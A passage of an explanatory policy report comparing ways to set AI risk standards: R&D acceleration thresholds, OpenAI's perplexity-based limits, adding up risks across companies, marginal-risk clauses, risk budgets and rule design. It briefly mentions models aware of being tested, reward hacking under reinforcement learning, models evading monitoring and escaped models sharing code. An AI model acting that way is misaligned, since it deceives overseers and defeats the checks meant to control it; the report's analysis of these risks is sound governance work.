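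The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, their normal rate before the change was about 8.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview would come out at 5.1 times that rate, just over the threshold. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether the baseline should cover 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone, so whoever writes a standard would have to choose the period before anyone knew which choice suited them.

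### Triggers that come too late

A threshold based on the pace of progress can only detect an acceleration after it has happened. Researchers build a new model with the help of older ones, so its score shows how useful the older models were. By the time the score is available, the company may already be using the new model to build the next one.

Waiting for a public release lengthens the delay. Thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A company could also postpone a release to stay below the threshold, which is why Anterola and colleagues would ideally count from the date a model becomes available internally.

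In May, the testing organisation METR (2026) had raised a related concern in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It argued that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for earlier indicators. In August, Anthropic still judged that the pace had not doubled, but was less confident than before, SiliconANGLE reported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined that judgement. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls their early-warning threshold.

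METR also spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

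The common rule's threshold of five times the normal pace is far outside METR's interval, so Anthropic would not be close to it. But the measurements alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold of double the pace, which falls inside the interval.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

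Anthropic activated the part of its policy on automated research under the test for a dramatic acceleration. It did not declare that AI could replace its researchers, which is the other way to meet the threshold. Its plan for this stage calls for more security research, monitoring, testing and reporting, but not a pause. Anthropic did later postpone the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January to allow time to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

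A forecast lets a company act sooner but is harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Another company could look at similar internal evidence, expect less from its next model and announce nothing.

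Measuring how AI research is done could give an earlier warning without relying on a forecast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how a company divides its computing power. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means that it completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Other companies could publish the same figure, but there is no standard method for calculating it yet.

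### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is available earlier than any of these scores. Companies would not go beyond a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

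In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Companies then train it further with other methods, notably reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining. Pachocki reports its logarithm, also called the loss. If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss would be −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A better model gives the correct token a higher probability, so its loss is lower.

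GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. The company began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics after it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. His main argument for the measure is that a company can test only for dangers it has thought of, but might be able to use the loss to anticipate a leap in ability before anyone knows what the leap will be. The loss has also stayed useful from GPT-3.5 to the present, unlike most tests.

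PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI has not proposed a first limit or a date. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called more broadly for flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that the loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The biggest is that it misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he gave for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

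| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

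Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around ever-larger pretraining might miss progress that companies made by other means, such as giving models more time to reason.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. He cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. A company close to the limit might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. The loss on code would stay high, but the finished model might be just as capable.

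A limit could even make AI more dangerous if companies responded by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan's evidence for this is suggestive at best. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But he concedes that models' growing awareness of being tested makes these results harder to interpret.

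For now, the loss is hard to compare across companies. Each company measures it on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Slopes can show which company is speeding up, but a limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each one. The loss per token also depends on how a model divides text. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Only the first would be within a limit of 0.80.

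Companies could fix that by using the same text and dividing the total by its number of characters. But if they published the text, models might learn it in training. An outside body would have to keep it secret and test each company's model on it before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, including the differences between companies and the fact that loss doesn't reflect later training. He adds that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that near the minimum a small drop could mean a large gain in ability. In that case, evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large gains.

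The two scientists disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants a combination that includes capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. A standard could use the loss as an early warning and the capability score as a later check, and require stronger safeguards if either crossed its limit. GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss limit and o3 the capability limit. A company that kept its loss artificially high would still have to explain its model's capability score.

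## Can the risks from several companies be added up?

Society bears the combined risk from all AI companies, so Caputo and colleagues want governments to be able to see the total, but tier labels do little to show it.

Suppose a standard defines "High" as a 0.1% to 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Three High models could pose a combined risk of about 0.3% to 3%, even if their risks don't overlap. A government that wants to keep the total below 1% can't tell from the labels whether these models exceed the limit. Five models with a 0.09% chance each would all be rated below High, but together they could be more dangerous than one model that only just reached High. Most real labels are even harder to add, because they describe abilities and come with no probability.

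### Adding probabilities

Companies could publish estimates instead of labels. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid causing one is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, depending on how the risks overlap, and that range widens over time.

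| How the five risks overlap | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All five companies fail together or not at all | 1% | 9.6% |
| Half of each company's risk has a shared cause | 3% | 26% |
| Independent | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Never two in the same year | 5% | 40.1% |

In the 3% case, there is a 0.5% chance each year that something defeats all five companies' safeguards, such as a published trick that gets past every filter. Each company also has a 0.5% chance each year of failing for its own reasons. These are six independent ways to fail, so the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3%.

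The risks from different AI companies are likely to share causes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that the companies all use similar technology, so if it turns out to be unsafe at one of them, it is probably unsafe at the others too. To calculate a total, a government would therefore need to know what could go wrong at each company, not just how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

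Expected harm is easier to add, because overlap in timing doesn't change it. If each catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the five companies' expected deaths are 5 × 1% × 10,000 = 500 a year. The total is the same whether there are five separate 1% chances of 10,000 deaths or a single 1% chance of 50,000. But the sum assumes that each catastrophe kills different people. If two AIs escape human control and either one alone would have killed everyone, the second adds nothing to the death toll.

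### When attackers can choose

Risks from misuse are harder to add up because attackers can switch between models. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that criminal gangs can use to break into hospital networks. Each company correctly estimates that the gangs would do $10 million of damage a year if its model were the only one available. The five estimates add up to $50 million, but they all describe the same gangs attacking the same hospitals, so the actual damage would be $10 million.

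Now the companies begin to install filters, each of which stops nine gangs out of ten.

| Companies with a filter | Sum of the five estimates | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $10 million |
| Four | $14 million | $10 million |
| All five | $5 million | $1 million to $4.1 million |

With filters on four of the five models, the sum has fallen by almost three-quarters, but the hospitals are no safer because every gang has moved to the fifth model. The damage falls only once that model has a filter too, and even then it may not fall to $1 million. It does if all the filters stop the same gangs, but if they fail independently, a gang that tries each model in turn has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of getting past at least one filter.

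Real attackers don't switch between models this freely. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, and may stay with a famous one that is less useful to them. Moving from a model that runs on a company's servers to one they have to run themselves can also be difficult. The total damage is therefore usually higher than the damage from the worst model alone, but lower than the sum.

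The combined risk from several companies' models can exceed the sum of their separate risks when attackers use the models together, and no company would discover this by testing only its own model. Suppose an attack has two stages. One model succeeds at getting into a network 50% of the time and at moving through it 20% of the time, while another has these rates reversed. Either model alone completes 10% of attacks. Attackers who use each model for its stronger stage complete 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which is more than the 20% from adding the two rates.

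Accident risks are simpler to add. If a model gives harmful health advice, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, so adding the companies' estimates works reasonably well as long as each company counts only its own users. Loss of control is harder to classify. Williams and colleagues suggest that two models with a 1% chance each could double the risk, and that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. But because the models share technology, their failures may largely coincide, in which case the combined risk may be well below double.

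So no single formula works for every risk. For misuse, it would be better for one body to estimate the risk once, assuming attackers can use any available AI model, than to add up the companies' separate estimates. That body could start from the calculation by type of attack described in the previous section. Companies would supply test results and data on their safeguards, and governments would supply what they know about the attackers.

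### Marginal risk

Many companies avoid the problem of estimating total risk by estimating marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. This is often sensible. Criminals attacked hospitals long before AI, and nobody should blame a model for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

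Measuring each model's risk against a baseline that includes other recent AI models can hide the total increase. Suppose hospitals lose $100 million a year to attacks, and each new model adds 10% to whatever the losses were before its release. After ten releases, the losses are $100 million × 1.1¹⁰, or about $259 million, yet each company could report an increase of only 10%. Measured against a fixed baseline from before the first release, the increase would be 159% by the tenth model, which is much harder to overlook.

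*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It recommends that companies state their choice and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline, like those OpenAI and Anthropic use for some biological risks, prevents the slow drift as long as nobody changes its date.

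Dividing progress into smaller steps also makes each step look safer. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. The LessWrong post mentions a limit on how fast a company may add risk, but its author hadn't seen anybody propose one. Such a limit would at least stop a company from making its contribution look smaller by releasing models more often.

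Marginal risk has a more serious flaw as a way to divide responsibility. In the hospital example with no filters, withdrawing any one of the five models would change nothing, because the gangs would use another. Each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, so the marginal risks add up to zero even though the five models together cause $10 million of damage a year. Adding up the companies' separate estimates instead gives five times the true total.

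Courts have faced the same problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill without its asbestos, but some jurisdictions hold every mine liable. None would be liable under a test like Meta's, which is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster.

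### Downloadable models

The case for assessing marginal risk seems strongest for models with downloadable weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such a model adds little risk if it offers only abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. The framework recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for downloadable models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them.

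The best closed models keep improving. In April 2026, a downloadable model with the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview would have been among the most dangerous in the world. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into much better defended networks, so the same downloadable model might qualify for lighter treatment when compared with the best closed models, even though it could do hospitals just as much damage. Comparing abilities alone also understates the risk that releasing a downloadable model adds, because a criminal can strip out the filters and monitoring that closed models keep.

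The baseline is also hard to lower. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can withdraw a closed model quickly but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. If each downloadable release then becomes the baseline for the next, the accepted level of risk can only rise.

European transport regulators avoid this with a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. When a new signalling system replaces an old one, the total risk therefore stays the same or falls. But a new AI model usually joins the models already available instead of replacing them, so it can increase the total risk even if it is no more dangerous than its predecessors.

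### What companies promise about competitors

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. One company's weak safeguards can therefore become a reason for another to weaken its own.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

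The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific. Google wrote that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It also wrote that it might lower its recommended security for a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of less secure public models. In an earlier version, Google stated more openly that its adoption of the protocols might depend on what others did, but it later removed that line.

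Anthropic's position has changed the most. In 2023 it would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another company had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. It argued that the risk from the whole industry is what matters to society, and that if careful companies pause, the least careful ones will set the pace.

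Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with commitments to strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker commitments, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower any safeguards already in place.

The conditions for strengthening apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay development until it can. Anthropic announced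 in November that it had met the threshold, so these promises could apply now, but both depend on strong evidence about other companies that it may not have.

### Are the competitor clauses justified?

A reader's reply to the LessWrong post shows why a company might accept a risk that it considers terrible. Suppose three companies each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to build it decides the outcome, and has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance that at least one company succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 99.2% × 90%, or about 89.3%. If one company drops out, the chance of disaster falls only to 86.4%.

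If one company drops out, the risk falls by less than three percentage points. A company that believed it could do useful safety research by staying in the race might reasonably stay. But if all three stopped together, they would remove the entire 89.3% risk. Marginal risk can therefore be useful to a company that cannot change what its competitors do, but it is a bad basis for an industry standard, which is meant to change every company's behaviour at once.

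There is also a good argument for candour. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's change, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but became more positive after studying it more closely. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave a promise in place that it won't follow. If Anthropic had left both the promise and its escape clause in place, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

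Whether a clause does any harm depends partly on how well a company can judge its competitors. Companies have trouble measuring their own models' abilities, and they know much less about anyone else's. A competitor may keep its safeguards secret, or achieve the same protection in a way that outsiders can't see. A company is also a poor judge of a rival's safeguards if it would save money by finding them weak.

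Even perfect information would not prevent a race to the bottom. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer helps, but it sets no minimum level of protection. If the weakest company's filter stops 20% of attacks, a company that made this promise could weaken its own filter from 90% to 25% and still keep that part of it. OpenAI would also have to show that the overall risk didn't meaningfully increase, so how far it could lower its protections would depend largely on what increase it considers meaningful.

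The clauses are most dangerous when they apply to things competitors haven't done yet. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's 2024 clause came close to this because it covered a competitor that was merely "on track" to pass a threshold.

Anthropic now has extra rules for decisions that rely on marginal risk. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because others would pose the risk anyway, it must explain how it compares with its competitors, what the benefits are and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant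 risks in absolute terms. A shared standard could require every company to publish the absolute figure next to the marginal one, so that outsiders would notice the total rising even when each addition looked small.

### A risk budget for society

A government could instead set a total risk budget, for example a 1% chance per year of an AI catastrophe from any source, and divide it among the companies. (The Oxford memo's "risk budget" covers only a single model.) Caputo and colleagues would presumably leave the total, like other limits on risk, to governments and the public.

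Regulators of nuclear power and aviation, the obvious precedents, mostly limit the risk per unit of activity. According to Behrens and Özcan, US nuclear operators must keep the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million per reactor-year. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The US aviation limit applies to each flight-hour.

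With limits like these, the total risk grows with the industry. If 100 plants each had a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, the chance of at least one would be about 1% a year, and with 400 plants it would be about 4%. Nuclear regulators can keep track of this because nobody may build or run a plant without a licence, and plants take years to build. AI companies release new models every few months, and it isn't obvious what a limit should apply to. With a limit per model, a company could release five specialised models instead of one general model and be allowed five times the risk. With a limit per company, every new company would raise the total.

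A fixed total avoids that, but someone has to divide it among the companies. If five companies shared a 1% budget equally, each would get 0.2%. A sixth company would reduce everyone's share to about 0.17%, and the existing five might have to strengthen their safeguards or withdraw models. The government could prevent this by holding part of the budget in reserve. If it reserved a fifth, the first five companies would get 0.16% each, and the remaining 0.2% would cover one newcomer with a full share or several with smaller ones. Until newcomers used the reserve, society would face less risk.

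Equal shares would favour small companies and encourage large ones to split up. Shares based on current use would favour the largest companies, and perhaps reward those that had released the most before the rules began. An auction would raise money for the public and push companies to find cheaper safeguards, but newcomers might be unable to afford a share, and the highest bidder's models might not do the most good.

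Substitution complicates all of these schemes. If the five unfiltered hospital-hacking models together cause $10 million of damage, the government has to decide how much of that to charge each company. Game theorists would probably suggest the Shapley value, which averages what each company adds over every possible order of release. Whichever model comes first adds $10 million and the others add nothing, so each company's average is $2 million. Unlike the separate estimates or the marginal risks, these charges add up to the actual damage. But each company's charge depends on what the others do, so if four of them install filters, the fifth is charged more although its model hasn't changed.

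The budget would also have to treat downloadable models differently from closed ones. A company that withdraws a closed model after two years gets that part of its share back. If a downloadable model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, it uses a tenth of the 1% budget for as long as people keep using it, even if the company that released it goes bankrupt.

The main obstacle is measurement. A share of 0.2% means little when two groups of experts can differ tenfold about the same scenario, and a company with an optimistic estimate could release models that a more candid competitor had to hold back. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a budget that limits the expected harm from each component of an AI system rather than from each company. This could help a company find where its risk comes from, but it doesn't settle how much risk each company should be allowed.

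For now, a government could use the total to set priorities and enforce them with measurable limits. Requiring the same minimum safeguards for every similarly capable model would probably reduce misuse more than tradable shares would, since attackers look for the least protected model. For accidents, the government could limit the rate of harm per user and monitor growth in the number of users.

### Setting benefits against risks

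A budget that counted only risks would treat a model that helps to cure diseases the same as an equally risky one that writes advertisements. Caputo and colleagues think that the benefits of some models may justify a somewhat higher risk, and that numerical tiers could eventually provide a common framework for comparing benefits and risks. They would postpone this comparison until companies and researchers can measure both better.

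Their reasons are mostly practical. AI's economic benefits are spread thinly and hard to trace to a particular model. Nobody can say in advance how likely one model is to help cure cancer. Even with good data, it is unclear how to weigh faster economic growth, less loneliness and deaths in a terrorist attack against one another.

Drug regulators already compare benefits with risks, but their task is easier. Clinical trials measure both in the same patients, and regulators can revise their judgement as reports of side effects come in. The person who takes the drug also gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk. The hospital-hacking model benefits its customers, but the patients whose operations are cancelled may never have used it.

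Uncertainty about rare disasters can also make the calculation inconclusive. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and has a small chance of causing a $300 billion disaster. At a 1% chance, the expected harm is $3 billion and the release looks worthwhile, but at 2% the harm is $6 billion and the release looks like a mistake. If plausible estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the expected harm is anywhere from $300 million to $30 billion, and the calculation can't show whether to release the model. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such cases. They mention methods from climate planning that test a decision against many possible futures, but these are largely untested for advanced AI.

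Companies already weigh risks against benefits in their own ways. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and those benefits may include its own safety research and influence on policy. Meta considers benefits when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues warn that if this leads Meta to choose weaker safeguards, companies that compare themselves with Meta could weaken theirs too.

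A company that uses marginal risk to dismiss most of the harm its model does, on the grounds that a competitor would have caused it anyway, should at least treat the benefits the same way. If criminals could easily switch to another model, most customers probably could too.

Cybersecurity may be the best place to try the comparison, because some of the benefits and harms can be measured in money. If a model helps gangs do an extra $10 million of damage to hospitals, but helps hospitals fix flaws that would have cost them $12 million, the sector as a whole gains $2 million. The release would still be unfair to a small hospital with nobody to install the fixes, because it would face better-equipped attackers and get none of the savings.

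## How much room should a standard leave for different methods?

A limit on risk, whether it covers one model or the whole industry, leaves open how a company should meet it. A standard can prescribe a safeguard, a result, or a process for managing the risk. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call these approaches technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. For the model that can break into hospital networks, the rules might look like this:

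| What the rule prescribes | Example | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard | The company must screen every request with an approved type of filter | Current knowledge of which filters work |
| A result | Expert attackers must get past the safeguards in no more than 5% of attempts | A test that resembles real attacks |
| A process | The company must work out how gangs could misuse the model, choose and test safeguards, and revise its plan after incidents | Access to the company's records, and staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one |

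A rule that requires a specific safeguard, such as a filter, is the easiest to check, because an inspector can see whether the filter is running. But the company still complies after somebody publishes a way to defeat the filter. A rule that requires a result avoids this problem and lets the company choose its own methods, but it only works if someone can measure the result, which is hard for disasters that have never happened.

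Process rules are appealing for AI because they require neither a known best safeguard nor a reliable measure. Coglianese and Lazer studied such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and concluded that they can be effective. However, regulators have to involve themselves much more deeply in a company's work, people disagree about what good management is, and a company can complete every required step but do each one badly.

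A standard can use different kinds of rules for different practices. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers nine AI safety practices separately, including testing models, protecting their weights and monitoring misuse. For each practice, it examines how specific the requirement should be, at most, and who should specify it.

### Mandated safeguards or a free choice

The Oxford memo describes two ways of matching safeguards to tiers. One is a result rule, which allows any mix of safeguards that brings the risk down to an acceptable level. The other is a safeguard rule, which sets a mandatory list for each tier.

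Suppose that, without safeguards, the hospital-hacking model would add $40 million a year to hospitals' losses, and that the limit is $10 million (both figures are invented). The company can choose from three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Share of the remaining harm it stops | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 60% | $2 million |
| Account monitoring | 50% | $1 million |
| Identity checks | 70% | $5 million |

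If free to choose, the company would combine the filter with monitoring. That costs $3 million and leaves $40 million × 0.4 × 0.5 = $8 million of harm. If the regulator required the filter and identity checks, the company would pay $7 million and the harm would fall to $4.8 million.

The cheaper mix meets the limit only if the estimates are right. If monitoring stops 30% of the remaining harm instead of 50%, the total is $11.2 million, which is over the limit. If monitoring mostly catches gangs that the filter has already stopped, the total stays close to $16 million. A regulator that lets companies choose their safeguards therefore needs to know how much each safeguard reduces the risk, in the same unit as the limit, and how the safeguards work together. Caputo and colleagues suggest reporting requirements, outside audits or safety cases to check this. They expect this freedom to increase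 innovation, because a company with cheaper or more effective safeguards could release models more easily.

Mandates require fewer measurements, but the regulator has to know the best current practice and keep its requirements up to date. According to the memo, they are more attractive if the regulator doesn't trust companies to weigh costs against risks. They also suit safeguards whose results are hard to observe. A company can test how many attacks its filter blocks, but a year without theft of its model's weights could mean either that its security is good or that no capable thief has tried.

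Neither option helps if attackers can remove or bypass the safeguards. In that case, according to the memo, an extremely capable model may belong in an unacceptable tier despite its safeguards, and the company should not release it until the safeguards can withstand attack.

### Anthropic's move from lists to arguments

Anthropic has applied all three kinds of rule to itself. Its 2023 policy listed safeguards for each AI Safety Level. In October 2024 it replaced much of this detail with standards that the safeguards had to meet. Since February 2026 it has recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, without specifying which tests and safeguards the argument should use.

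The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how quickly precise rules can go out of date. In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic dropped a sixfold safety buffer because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. It also dropped a rule to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities. It changed the interval between full assessments from three months of improvements to a model to six, after finding that its teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. It also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Such abilities would instead prompt further testing, because Anthropic had decided that the ones it originally had in mind didn't justify the safeguards.

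When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it wrote that the ASL-3 safeguards had been feasible at a reasonable cost, but that the protections it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited the research organisation RAND, which calls its own strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

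The thresholds were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Williams and Freund mention a further justification for the change, which is that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause.

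The fixed levels did have one clear success in driving innovation. The ASL-3 standard demanded more protection than Anthropic had at the time, so the company had to develop more accurate classifiers, which are filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. A requirement to make a strong argument may push a company less, because the company can also respond by improving its argument.

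This is close to the critics' main complaint. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. thezvi argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself, and that even people who trust Anthropic may not want OpenAI, Google or Meta to do the same. thezvi concedes that a government with the power to veto releases could abuse it, but wants more concrete requirements until there is a process that people can trust.

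Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Because companies may disagree about what makes a risk assessment good, its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their models are safe, and whether their arguments are adequate. Its own arrangements are much weaker:

- An outside expert has to review a risk report in only two cases: if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and has lost so much to redaction that readers can't judge its conclusions.
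- The reviewer's opinion is public, unless the Trust has asked for a private review, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision.
- A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

The company can also rewrite the policy. In May 2025, the month it first used the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued, plausibly, that the main danger at that level came from many people getting past the filters, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. But when a company changes a requirement just as it starts to apply, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change improved the rule or weakened it.

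Williams and Freund describe the current arrangement as Anthropic grading its own homework. They also warn the industry against settling on one approach too early, and praise Anthropic for continuing to revise its policy. These views are compatible because a company can make firm promises without restricting its methods. For example, they suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or require board approval for models above a certain capability level.

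Anthropic already has at least one suitable goal. It wants to develop a way of testing its safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report flaws. This goal specifies a result but leaves the method open, and an outsider could check whether it has been met. But it is part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public targets that the company says are not hard commitments. Making it a hard commitment would address much of the critics' complaint.

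### What banks did with a similar freedom

Banking regulators have tested this kind of freedom on a much larger scale. Banks must hold capital, such as shareholders' money, to absorb losses. To work out how much, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier loans, and adds the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio is its capital divided by this total. If a bank has $100 million of loans with an average risk weight of 50%, its risk-weighted assets are $50 million, and $5 million of capital gives it a ratio of 10%. If it lowers the average weight to 40%, the ratio rises to 12.5% without any new capital.

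Under international rules called Basel II, which came into use around 2008, many large banks could calculate risk weights with their own models. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from many countries, later checked how consistent the results were. For its July report, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers, so differences in their results came from the banks' methods and their national rules.

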